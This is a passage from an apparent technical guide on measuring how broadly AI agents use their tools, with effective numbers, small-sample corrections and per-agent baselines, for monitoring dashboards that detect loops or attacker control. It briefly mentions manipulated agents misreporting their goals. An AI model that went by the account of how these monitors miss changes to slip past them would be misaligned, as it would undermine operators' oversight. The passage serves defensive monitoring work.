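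Order 1 is probably the best default for a general summary. Jost argues that only order 1 weights each type exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare types and higher orders favour common ones. It also responds to loops, as in the example above, without completely ignoring less-used tools.

Order 2 suits questions about the agent's main workload. *BeDivFuzz* (2022), a paper on fuzzing (testing programs with many generated inputs), describes order 1 as the number of "typical" types and order 2 as the number of "common" or dominant ones. Order 2 is also quick to calculate from raw counts. It is the square of the total number of calls divided by the sum of the squared counts, which for the support agent is 40,000 / 13,650, or 2.93. Order infinity contains the same information as the largest share, which is easier to explain.

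Which of two agents has the higher effective number of tools can depend on the order. An agent that spreads its calls evenly over three tools has an effective number of 3 at every order. The support agent's number is higher at order 0 (5) and order 1 (3.54), but lower at order 2 (2.93) and order infinity (2). It would be a mistake to call either agent broader based on only one order.

This also happens with real data. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold (2012) compared surveys of a Caribbean coral reef from 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, but its effective number of species at order 1 and above was higher by two or three because the remaining species were more evenly balanced. Among 16 separate seabed sites, at least 53 of the 120 pairs reversed in rank at some order.

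Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting the effective number against the order, a curve they call a diversity profile. The curve never rises as the order increases and is flat when all types are equally common. A steep drop between orders 0 and 1 indicates many rare types. The whole curve may be excessive for a monitoring dashboard, and *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) treats orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity as enough in practice.

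### Evenness, the Gini coefficient and unused tools

An evenness measure doesn't show how many tools an agent uses, though its range of 0 to 1 makes it appealing. Evenness is 1 whether an agent divides its calls equally between two tools or among fifty.

Normalised evenness can change with the number of tools even when the degree of imbalance arguably stays the same. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, compares mixes in which the effective number is always half the number of types. Normalised evenness is 0.5 with 4 types, 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. Dividing the effective number by the number of types gives 0.5 in every case. For the support agent, this ratio is 3.54 / 5, or 0.71.

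The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use to measure income inequality, has a similar problem. It is the average difference in calls between two tools drawn at random, with repeats allowed, divided by twice the average number of calls per tool. It is 0 when all tools get the same number of calls and approaches 1 when one of many tools gets all the calls. For the support agent's five tools, the average difference is 36 and the average number of calls is 40, so the coefficient is 36 / 80, or 0.45.

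This calculation leaves out the tools that the agent had available but never called. The support agent had eight tools available and never used three of them. If we include those three as zeros, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.66, and if the operator then makes eight more tools available, it rises to 0.83. The agent's calls are the same in each case, but someone who saw only the coefficient might conclude that they had become much more concentrated.

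| Tools included | Gini coefficient | Effective number, order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 used | 0.45 | 3.54 |
| 8 available | 0.66 | 3.54 |
| 16 available | 0.83 | 3.54 |

The effective number is the same in every row because a tool with no calls adds nothing to the sum. Leinster and Cobbold list this among the basic properties any diversity measure should have. Unused tools do lower normalised evenness if the analyst divides by the maximum for the tools available. With eight tools available, the support agent's evenness would be 0.61 instead of 0.785.

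Leaving out the unused tools avoids this problem, but then the Gini coefficient doesn't reflect some kinds of narrowing. If an agent goes from using five tools equally to using two tools equally, the coefficient stays at 0, while the effective number falls from 5 to 2. The Gini coefficient is reasonable for comparing agents that all have the same fixed list of tools, but that condition often won't hold because lists supplied through MCP can change.

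### Breadth within agents and differences between them

Effective numbers also help with the earlier example of a lead agent and four sub-agents, where we couldn't tell from the pooled calls whether the sub-agents were specialists or generalists.

Jost's method for order 1 can distinguish these cases. It averages the agents' entropies, weighting each agent by its share of the calls, and converts the average to an effective number of tools for a typical agent. The effective number for the pooled calls, divided by this within-agent number, measures how much the agents' tool mixes differ. The ratio is 1 if all the agents have the same mix, and equals the number of agents if they share no tools and make equal numbers of calls.

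| Sub-agents (leaving out delegation calls) | Within a typical agent | Pooled | Pooled / within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses one tool of its own | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Each uses all four tools equally | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The entropies are averaged before they are converted to effective numbers, because averaging the effective numbers directly can produce a higher figure for a typical agent than for the whole group, which makes no sense. In Jost's view, effective numbers are for presenting the result after all the calculations with entropies are complete.

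Dividing one raw entropy by another is worse, because it can make completely different groups look alike. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. Effective numbers show that the average community has half of the total diversity. But the ratio of the average community's entropy to the total entropy is 0.85, and the same ratio for the Gini-Simpson index is 0.99, which suggests the communities are almost identical. These ratios could make a fleet of agents with completely separate jobs look just as uniform.

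Order 1 is the safer choice for agents that make very different numbers of calls. Jost advises against using the Gini-Simpson index to separate within-group from between-group diversity when the groups have unequal weights, because the average has no agreed definition in that case.

### Stopping near-duplicate tools from counting as breadth

All the measures so far treat any two tools as completely different. If a developer adds a second article search tool that nearly duplicates the first, and the agent splits its searches evenly between them, the agent appears to use a wider range of tools even though its work hasn't changed. Leinster and Cobbold made the same complaint about the usual diversity indices in ecology, which give six species of barnacle the same score as six dramatically different species.

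Their remedy is to give every pair of types a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and to replace each tool's own share with the share of calls that go to tools like it. For tool i, this adjusted share is

sᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between tools i and j, and every tool has a similarity of 1 with itself. The effective number of order q is then

D = (Σ pᵢ sᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

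with the limit e^(−Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ) at order 1. If all the similarities between different tools are 0, the adjusted shares equal the ordinary shares and the formula turns back into the earlier one.

If an agent splits its calls equally between two article-search tools with a similarity of 0.9, each tool has an adjusted share of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The effective number is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, at every order, so the agent effectively uses barely more than one tool. If the tools were an article search and a refund, with a similarity of 0, the effective number would be 2. A similarity of 0.5 would give about 1.33.

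The correction also works when the agent uses other tools too. For example, the developer might split the support agent's article search into two such tools, each handling 50 of the 100 searches.

| Effective number | One search tool | Two, treated as unrelated | Two, with similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 5 | 6 | 5.05 |
| Order 1 | 3.54 | 5.01 | 3.63 |
| Order 2 | 2.93 | 4.62 | 3.04 |

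Splitting the tools raises the effective number of tools at order 1 by about 41% without the correction and by under 3% with it. If the split tools were identical in every respect (a similarity of 1), the corrected number would not change.

Accounting for similarity can lower the effective number of tools but never raise it, because a tool's adjusted share is never smaller than its unadjusted share. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), a preprint that applies the formula to places in AI-generated images, wrongly states that the ordinary Hill number is the smaller of the two.

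It is hard to decide how similar two tools are. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no single correct method, and argue that diversity always depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. This seems right for tools too, but it gives the analyst a lot of freedom. One crude option is to give tools in the same broad class, such as read or write, a similarity of 0.5. Another is to compare the text of their descriptions, but this could greatly overstate the similarity between a tool that reads a record and one that deletes it, because their descriptions would look alike even though their effects are completely different.

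These choices can reverse a comparison. In one set of butterfly data, Leinster and Cobbold found that the forest canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey when they treated all species as unrelated. They then gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a value they say they chose arbitrarily. With that value, the understorey was more diverse than the canopy at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. An operator should therefore fix the similarities before looking at the results, and also report the effective number calculated without them.

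### What the 2026 tests on agent traces establish

The "tool entropy" in Arigbabu's June 2026 preprint is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the tools' shares of calls. The preprint's 72 synthetic runs cover each combination of four patterns of agent behaviour and six tasks three times. Converting the published entropies to effective numbers of tools makes them easier to compare.

| Synthetic agent | Tool entropy (bits) | Effective number, order 1 | Success rate |
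|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 0 | undefined (no calls) | 38.9% |
| Search only | 0 | 1 | 72.2% |
| Search and code | 0.722 | 1.65 | 61.1% |
| Planner and executor | 0.811 | 1.75 | 77.8% |

All of the values lie below two effective tools. An agent that makes three quarters of its calls to one tool and the rest to another has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and a four-to-one split gives 0.722. The preprint doesn't publish the counts behind its values, so other mixes could also have produced them. Still, the test covers only a small part of the range that a real agent with a dozen tools might show.

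The entropy in the table is higher for the agents that Arigbabu designed to use more kinds of tool. This confirms that the software calculates the formula correctly and that the formula behaves as expected when the answer is known. The success rates don't rise steadily with entropy, but the runs are synthetic, so the rates aren't good evidence for or against a link between the two.

The preprint then reports six real runs of an agent that plans a course of study. Three used an OpenAI model with LangChain, a framework for building agents, and three used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google's Agent Development Kit. Both versions had a tool entropy of 2.000 bits, or four effective tools.

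The values match largely because Arigbabu mapped both sets of runs to the same planning trace, which has four planning steps and a final response. Four steps that each occur once always give 2 bits, so differences between the two systems had little or no chance of affecting the result. He acknowledges this and warns that the matching values are not evidence that the systems behave identically. The runs do show that one program can read records from two frameworks.

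Neither test supports using tool entropy as an alarm. None of the four synthetic patterns represents an agent that is stuck or under an attacker's control, and all six real runs succeeded, so there were no failures to detect. Arigbabu asks for more tasks, repeated runs, additional models and human review. A more direct test would cause known loops in real agents, then check whether tool entropy reveals them earlier than a simple count of calls and how often it gives false alarms on healthy runs.

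## Allowing for small numbers of calls

A log is only a sample of an agent's habits, but the formulas so far treat the shares in it as the agent's true shares. A short log usually makes an agent's tool use look narrower than it is. Four calls can't show more than four tools, and rarely used tools tend to be missing. Statisticians worked out corrections decades ago, but most of these corrections assume that each call is an independent random draw, which is a poor description of how an agent makes calls.

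### How much a short log hides

Suppose that the shares in the support-agent example are the agent's true long-run shares and that its calls are independent. Refunds make up 2.5% of calls, so the chance that 20 calls include no refund is 0.975^20, or 60%. The chance that they include no ticket update is 21%. The table shows what logs of different lengths would show on average. (For orders 1 and 2, it converts the average entropy and the average concentration into effective numbers.)

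| Calls in the log | Tools seen (order 0) | Effective number, order 1 | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

A small number of calls biases the plain count of tools the most. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* that every effective number depends on sample size, but that the bias shrinks as the order rises because higher orders give less weight to the rare types that a small sample misses.

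Real sessions often have few tool calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 4,300 coding-agent sessions. The median session has 25 calls, and a quarter have 8 or fewer. A few very long sessions raise the average to 101.

Averaging over many short traces doesn't remove the limit that few calls place on the effective number of tools. API-Bank, one of the test sets described in *TRACER* (2026), contains 50 tasks with 131 calls to 21 tools. *TRACER* gives the pooled entropy as 4.28 bits, or about 19 effective tools. But the average task has 2.6 calls, so the average effective number per task can't exceed 2.6, and adding more tasks of the same length would only make that average steadier. Both figures may be correct, since one task may need only two or three tools. The pooled figure measures variety across the whole test set, while the per-task average measures variety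 within a task, which is all that a single task's log can show.

### Correcting the entropy

The entropy calculated directly from observed shares is called the plug-in estimate. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that it is too low on average and derives the approximate size of the error for S tools and n calls:

bias ≈ −(S − 1)/(2n)

The derivation splits the plug-in entropy into two parts. If p̂ is a tool's observed share and p its true share, then

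−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p)

The observed shares equal the true shares on average, so the first part averages to the true entropy. The second sum measures how far the observed shares are from the true ones. It is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the result. In large samples, 2n times this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of S − 1, which gives the formula.

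With five tools, the bias is approximately 0.1 nats at 20 calls and 0.01 nats at 200. The approximation is close, since the exact bias for the support agent at 20 calls is 0.108 nats. A bias of 0.1 nats lowers the effective number of tools by about 10%, however large that number is.

The Miller-Madow correction adds (S − 1)/(2n) back, but S is hard to choose. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the correction for cases where the number of types is known, while *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number of types that appear in the sample. The number seen in a short log is often too low, but the number available can be far too high, because a tool the agent never uses causes no bias. If an agent has 50 tools available and makes 20 calls, using S = 50 adds 1.2 nats and multiplies the effective number by 3.4. The best compromise is probably the number of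 tools the agent has used in past sessions on the same kind of task.

The correction also assumes that the calls are random draws. Arigbabu's six real runs all had the same fixed trace, with a tool entropy of 2 bits, or four effective tools. He mentions no correction. Applying one to a single run would add 3/8 of a nat to the entropy and raise the effective number of tools to 5.8, although each run uses only four tools.

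No simple correction can be trusted in very sparse data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested several on mutual information, which is calculated from entropies. Where samples were plentiful, the Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. Where they were sparse, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. The alternatives designed for sparse data also failed there, but less obviously.

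It is therefore worth checking whether the correction could change the conclusion. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) did this for entropies based on only five sampled answers, where the correction can reach 0.4 nats. Its classifications depended on whether entropy rose from one reasoning step to the next, and the smallest rise it counted was 0.12 nats. If the number of distinct answers changed by one, the correction could change the comparison by only 0.1 nats, so the classifications held in those cases.

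### Correcting the Simpson concentration

Simpson concentration has an exact correction. The two random calls behind the ordinary formula can be the same call, which always matches itself. Leaving out those self-matches gives

λ = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where nᵢ is the number of calls to tool i. For the support agent, the top of the fraction is 9,900 + 2,450 + 870 + 210 + 20 = 13,450 and the bottom is 200 × 199 = 39,800. The result is 0.338, compared with 0.341 from the ordinary formula, and the effective number of order 2 rises from 2.93 to 2.96.

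If calls are independent, this estimate is right on average for any log with more than one call, and it doesn't require a guess about how many tools exist. That makes it the safest choice for short logs, but it can be far off in any one log. For example, four calls to four different tools give an estimated concentration of zero, which would imply an infinite effective number of tools.

### Estimating what the log has missed

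Sample coverage is the combined true share of all the tools that appear in a log. If an agent makes 3% of its calls to tools that the log doesn't contain, the coverage is 97%. It seems impossible to estimate this without knowing about the missing tools, but Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives a simple method, for which he largely credits Alan Turing:

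coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of tools the agent called exactly once. If we remove one call from the log, its tool is missing from the rest only if the agent called that tool once. This is true of a fraction f₁/n of the calls, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next call will go to a tool not yet seen.

The estimate is rough when there are few calls. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n calls, or a typical error of 18 percentage points at 20 calls and 3.5 points at 500. The estimate can also be too high. If the support agent's first four calls are all article searches, which happens 6% of the time if calls are independent, no tool appears exactly once and the estimated coverage is 100%. High estimated coverage is therefore good evidence only when the log is reasonably long.

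### Comparing traces of unequal length

Longer traces contain more tools, so comparing raw counts from traces of different lengths can give the wrong answer. The same problem appears in beetle data from two forest sites, which *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses as an example. The younger forest had 140 species among 976 beetles, while the old forest had 112 species among 237. Coverage was about 93% in the younger forest but 65% in the old one, where the next beetle had roughly a one in three chance of belonging to a species not yet seen.

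Rarefaction makes the comparison fairer by asking how many types the larger sample would have shown if it had been as small as the other. For a random subset of m calls out of n, the expected number of tools is

Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the subset misses tool i completely. Applied to the beetles, the formula gives about 70 species for 237 beetles from the younger forest. The old forest, with 112, was much the richer of the two.

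One invented agent session has 20 calls, divided 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 among five tools. A second invented session has 500 calls, divided 250, 125, 75, 35, 10, 3, 1 and 1 among eight tools.

| Measure | 20-call session | 500-call session | 500-call session rarefied to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools seen | 5 | 8 | 4.3 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
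| Estimated coverage | 95% | 99.6% | 95% |

The long session uses more tools in total, but it is narrower than the short one on every measure when the two are compared at an equal number of calls. Correcting both sessions instead of shortening the long one also shows the long session to be narrower, with 3.7 effective tools at order 1 and 2.9 at order 2, compared with 4.5 and 4.2 for the short session.

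If we drew 20 calls at random from the long session, we would see five or more tools about a third of the time, so the short session may not be broader. At most, the data show that the long session's three extra tools in the raw count are not evidence of greater breadth.

Equal size isn't always the fairest standard. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* gives the usual objection that a sample large enough to capture nearly all of a simple community may capture much less of a varied one. Chao and Jost propose cutting the samples to equal coverage instead. The choice makes little difference in this example because 20 calls give about 95% coverage in both sessions.

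Rarefaction discards data, but the theory behind it can also be used to predict what a short log would have shown if it had been longer. For the number of types, Chao and colleagues consider such predictions reliable only up to about double or triple the original size. It would be reasonable to predict how many tools a 20-call session would have used after 40 calls, but not after 500.

### Why intervals should come from whole sessions

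An agent's next call depends heavily on its last one. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) analysed 6,014 calls from 322 runs of an agent in a simulated science environment. The entropy of the next call was 3.50 bits ignoring order, 2.52 bits given the previous call and 1.93 bits given the previous two. In 88.7% of cases, the agent followed a command to go somewhere with a command to look around, so the second call of that pair added little new information.

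The second of those drops is less certain than the first because more of it could come from the same small-sample bias. Jia and Li's test for the second drop has 3,914 degrees of freedom. By the reasoning behind the Miller-Madow formula, fitting that many free parameters to 6,014 calls could lower the entropy by roughly 0.47 bits even if the earlier call had no influence, and the reported drop is 0.59 bits. For the first drop, the bias could account for only 0.04 of the 0.98 bits.

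Dependence between calls matters most when an analyst puts an interval around a measure. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole sessions rather than single calls keeps related calls together, so the bootstrap doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

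Recent work on agents already does this for other measures. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) resamples whole episodes between 2,000 and 10,000 times because the commands within an episode aren't independent, and *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples whole runs for the same reason. Neither paper reports the interval from resampling single steps, so a made-up example is needed to show the difference. Suppose the support agent's 200 calls came from ten sessions of 20 calls each, and the sessions were of two kinds.

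| Sessions | Article search | Order look-up | Customer look-up | Ticket update | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy questions, each | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five order problems, each | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten together | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The effective number of order 1 is 3.54, as before. Treating the 200 calls as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 3.9. When we resample sessions instead, the number of policy sessions varies like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the middle 95% of resamples have between two and eight. The effective number is 4.07 with two policy sessions and 2.68 with eight, so the interval is 2.7 to 4.1, twice as wide as the first. Because this wider interval includes 3, an operator could no longer be confident that the agent's typical breadth was above 3.

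The effect can be much larger if one session dominates. In the 75 failed runs that Zhou and colleagues pooled, every tool step came from one long run. About 37% of resamples would leave that run out and show no tool use. An interval based on whole runs would stretch from zero to well above the pooled figure of 61%, so that figure establishes little.

Bootstrapping sessions doesn't remove the downward bias, because a resample can't contain a tool that was missing from the original log. Chao and colleagues deal with this by adding an estimate of the undetected types before they resample. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of sessions. With only three, it understates the standard error of a simple average by about 18%. It also assumes that sessions are independent, which may not be true if, for example, an outage affects a whole afternoon.

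### A working procedure

The thresholds below are judgements based on the arithmetic above. Nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

1. **Set a minimum number of calls.** Ten times one less than the number of tools the agent normally uses keeps the entropy bias to about 0.05 nats, or 5% of the effective number. For five tools this means 40 calls, and for twelve it means 110. Some theorists ask for more. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) assumes at least 15 observations per type in one of its error bounds, which would mean 75 calls for five tools, though this is a condition of a proof and not a recommended minimum.
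2. **Pool sessions that are too short.** More than half of the sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data would probably fail even the 40-call minimum. Pooling sessions on the same kind of task gives a usable figure for the agent's typical mix, but it can't show whether any one session was unusual.
3. **Choose the estimator.** Use the corrected Simpson concentration as the main figure when calls are scarce, and add the entropy with the Miller-Madow correction once the minimum is met. Report a plain count of tools as "at least" that many, together with the coverage. Before comparing counts, cut the logs to the same number of calls or the same coverage.
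4. **Calculate the interval by resampling whole sessions.** Ten sessions is a reasonable minimum. With fewer, list the value for each session instead. A single session can't show how much an agent varies from one session to the next, however many calls it contains.
5. **Report "too few calls to say" when the data can't settle the question.** This applies if the log is below the minimum and can't be pooled, if estimated coverage is below about 90%, if the correction would change the conclusion, or if the interval includes both values that would cause concern and values that wouldn't. A dashboard should show this result differently from a normal reading, because a session that ended after six calls may have ended because something went wrong.

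## Establishing what is normal for a given agent

An analyst needs a baseline to tell whether an effective number, even an accurate one, indicates a problem. The baseline is the range of values an agent shows in ordinary work on the same kind of task. A value of 2 might be routine for a coding agent but a sharp change for the support agent. Published records give some idea of what to expect, but the most detailed ones come from coding agents, so most operators will have to build baselines from their own logs.

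### How concentrated recorded tool use is

The most useful public evidence is SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of Claude Code and Codex traces. The July 2026 version contains 743,819 tool calls from 8,058 sessions by 52 users, going back to September 2025. The traces come from the research lab's own daily work, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the lab's projects and habits may bias the data.

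| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 305,005 | 438,814 |
| Most-used tool | Bash, 159,000 (52%) | exec_command, 252,000 (57%) |
| Second | Read, 64,000 (21%) | write_stdin, 76,000 (17%) |
| Third | Edit, 37,000 (12%) | exec, 47,000 (11%) |
| Top three together | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Effective number, order 2 | 2.9 to 3.0 | 2.6 to 2.7 |

The effective numbers in the last row are calculated from the rounded counts; SyFI TraceLab does not publish them. For Claude Code, the squared shares of the top three tools add up to 0.331. If the remaining 15% of calls were spread thinly over many tools, they would add almost nothing to this sum, and the effective number would be 1/0.331, or 3.0. If those calls fell on as few tools as possible, they would add at most 0.015, because no other tool can have more calls than Edit, and the effective number would be 2.9. The range for Codex is calculated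 the same way. SyFI TraceLab counts all MCP tools as one tool, but separating them would leave both values inside these ranges.

A plain count of tools would make the two agents look less alike. In the earlier version of the data that Zhu and colleagues analysed, Claude Code used 54 different tools and Codex used 31.

Agents with similar effective numbers may also work in different ways. SyFI Lab's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026) reports that 84.2% of Claude Code's shell calls run several programs, with an average of 5.62 programs per call. For Codex the figures are 28.7% and 1.53. Codex made about 264,000 shell calls to Claude Code's 159,000, yet by these averages Claude Code ran more than twice as many programs. About one in six of Codex's calls is to write_stdin, which it uses to wait for or interrupt a running command. Slow tests could therefore raise that tool's share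 even if the agent's approach to its work stayed the same.

The result also depends on the choice of unit. SyFI TraceLab places 73.4% of calls in its command-execution class, so the effective number is only about 1.8 classes at order 2. But a separate count in SyFI TraceLab classifies only 56.9% of the same calls as shell commands. This narrower count leaves out write_stdin and exec, whose combined total matches the difference of about 123,000 calls.

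All of these figures pool the sessions, so a few long ones weigh heavily in them. In the earlier version, the busiest 1% of sessions had at least 1,438 calls each, so together they accounted for at least 14% of all calls. The quieter half of the sessions accounted for at most about 8%. The pooled values describe the lab's total activity much better than they describe a typical session.

### What API samples and download counts add

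Anthropic's sample of 998,481 API calls covers a wider range of agents, from thousands of customers. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The published breakdown is by field, not by tool, so it doesn't show whether each agent relies on a few tools.

The sample's bias towards busy agents can be large. For example, if a coding job takes 100 calls and any other job takes 10, coding could account for half of all calls but only one job in 11. Because the sample doesn't link calls to each other, nobody can calculate the real proportion from it. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 whole sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but they all come from Claude Code.

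AISI's count of 177,436 published tools is less direct evidence of what agents do. To estimate use, AISI relied on downloads, which it could match to only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers. A download records an installation, but AISI counts it as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them, each download adds nine uses of reading and one of deleting, even if the agent only deletes files. AISI cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. As a partial check, it looked at recorded uses on Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads.

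Action tools are tools that change something outside the agent. AISI gives their starting share of downloads as 24% in a chart caption in its blog post but 27% in the full paper, which is the better figure to quote.

Counts of published tools also depend heavily on where researchers look. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026, nearly four times AISI's total from three months earlier. Cohere searched seven directories and AISI mainly two sources, so the difference is not a growth rate. Cohere says its data measure supply, not adoption. Neither collection can show what mix of calls is normal for any agent.

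### Why one threshold can't fit every agent

The TraceLab figures suggest that heavy concentration is ordinary for coding agents. An alert that fires when the three busiest tools account for more than 80% of calls would go off for the normal pooled traffic of both Claude Code and Codex. It would also go off every day for the support agent, whose three busiest tools account for 90% of its calls.

An alert with a stricter threshold, such as any order 2 value below 2, would never switch off for an agent that only searches a manual. It would also miss a large change in the support agent. If that agent made 200 article searches in a day instead of 100, its effective number of order 2 would fall from 2.93 to 2.06, still above the threshold.

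No universal threshold can avoid this, because a value that is healthy for one agent can be a warning sign for another. Knowing how breadth varies across agents in sales, finance or customer service would help, but the published records from those fields are much more limited than those from coding.

### Building a baseline

The procedure below is an untested proposal. The analyst first collects ordinary sessions that meet the minimum number of calls. These sessions should also be similar in length, because short logs make tool use look narrower. For each session, the analyst calculates the effective number and records the total number of calls.

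The sessions then need splitting by task type. The ten support sessions used earlier to illustrate resampling show why.

| Session of 20 calls | Article search | Order look-up | Customer look-up | Ticket update | Refund | Effective number, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy question | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Order problem | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 |

A value of 2.0 is normal for a policy question, but for an order problem it would mean that the agent's breadth had halved. An operator who used a single baseline for all sessions would not notice the drop.

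The analyst should assign the task type from the customer's request or the queue it came through, not from the tools the agent called. Otherwise, an order problem in which the agent gets stuck searching would look like a policy question, and the analyst would compare it with the wrong group. The model's own description of its goal is another possible source. Sanity's *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them* describes an optional field, added to every agent-facing tool on the company's MCP server, in which the model states what it is trying to achieve. This field is convenient, but a confused or manipulated agent may fill it in wrongly, so it is best used as a supplement.

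Splitting by agent version and by the list of available tools matters for similar reasons. Suppose an agent used only the exec_command tool last month and only the exec tool this month. Pooling the two months gives an effective number of 2, although the agent used only one tool in each month.

Every split leaves fewer sessions in each group. Three task types, two versions and two tool lists make 12 groups, so 1,200 sessions would leave an average of 100 in each, which is only just enough to estimate a low percentile. With 100 independent sessions, the fifth-lowest value is a reasonable estimate of the 5th percentile, but the share of all ordinary sessions that fall below it could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. With 20 sessions, the share below the lowest value could be anywhere from almost zero to 17%. If a group is too small, merging it with a similar one is better than relying on its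 extreme values.

#### Using percentiles

Percentiles are safer than the common rule of setting a threshold two standard deviations below the average. In the support example, half of the sessions have an effective number of about 2.0 and half about 4.1, so the average is about 3.1 and the standard deviation is about 1.04. The rule would put the threshold just under 1. An effective number can't fall below 1, so the alert could never go off.

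Percentiles are even more necessary for the number of calls. In the data Zhu and colleagues analysed, one session in ten had at least 176 calls, about seven times the median. An operator who treated anything above twice the average as suspicious would flag many sessions that were simply long.

Recording both a low and a high percentile of breadth makes sense because an agent can become unusually broad as well as unusually narrow. A lower limit at the 5th percentile flags about one ordinary session in 20, and whether that many false alarms is tolerable depends on how rare real faults are.

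#### Refreshing after a change

A baseline stops being valid when the model or the tools change, which happens often. SyFI TraceLab's data covers 30 models over ten months, 13 in Claude Code and 17 in Codex.

Its two versions also show how much an agent's mix of tool calls can change. In the earlier version, Codex made 95% of its calls to exec_command, write_stdin and apply_patch. In the July version, exec replaced apply_patch in third place, and the top three tools accounted for 85.3% of calls. If the newer data includes all of the older data, at least a fifth of the Codex calls added between versions went to exec. An operator comparing July's calls with the earlier baseline might have concluded that Codex was behaving abnormally.

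SyFI TraceLab doesn't explain the change, but a new Codex feature may be responsible. *Code mode*, from the documentation of another agent program, OpenClaw, describes a Codex mode in which the model writes JavaScript and a tool named exec runs it. *Code mode on v8*, a third-party copy of a change to the Codex source code, includes an instruction for the model to run all its other tools through exec and a companion tool.

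Other software has similar settings. Docker's *Code Mode* describes one that replaces all of an agent's individual tools with a single tool, which runs scripts that call the original tools. If the operator turned on such a setting, the support agent's effective number would drop from 3.54 to 1 without any change in the agent's work, unless the log also recorded the calls made inside each script.

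To refresh a baseline, an operator can run the same test tasks before and after the change and compare the results. This gives an early estimate of how far the normal range has moved, though the test tasks may not closely resemble real work. Until enough real sessions have accumulated, the dashboard should show that the agent has no current baseline, and the operator can use limits on the number of calls instead.

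A continuously updated baseline can hide a gradual decline. If the support agent's effective number fell by 3% a week, it would go from 3.54 to 1.60 in half a year, but each week would look almost the same as the one before. Also comparing the agent with a fixed reference period would reveal the decline.

#### Leaving out known-bad periods

A baseline is too permissive if it includes sessions in which something went wrong. If an outage left the agent stuck in 6% of the baseline sessions, and those sessions had the lowest values, the 5th percentile would be the value of a stuck session. An alert set at that level would miss most repeats of the same fault.

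The operator should remove a session from the baseline only for a recorded cause, such as an outage, a confirmed loop or an attack. Removing sessions just because their values are low would make ordinary variation look abnormal later. Recurring busy periods, such as the end of the month, belong in the baseline even if they are unusual.

Test runs should also go into a separate group. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions in its sample came from security evaluations, which an operator could easily mistake for normal work. The removed sessions are still worth keeping because they are the best available way to check whether an alert works.

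### When the tools change but their number doesn't

The effective number doesn't depend on which tools an agent uses, so comparing it with a baseline can't reveal a complete change of tools if the calls are spread as evenly as before. An agent has an effective number of 2 whether it divides its calls equally between reading files and searching or between deleting files and transferring money. To distinguish these cases, the analyst has to compare each named tool's share of the calls.

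The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard way to do this. Let P be the tool shares in the baseline, Q the shares in the new log, and M the average of the two, tool by tool. With H as the Shannon entropy in bits, the divergence is

JSD = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

| | Read | Search | Delete | Transfer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
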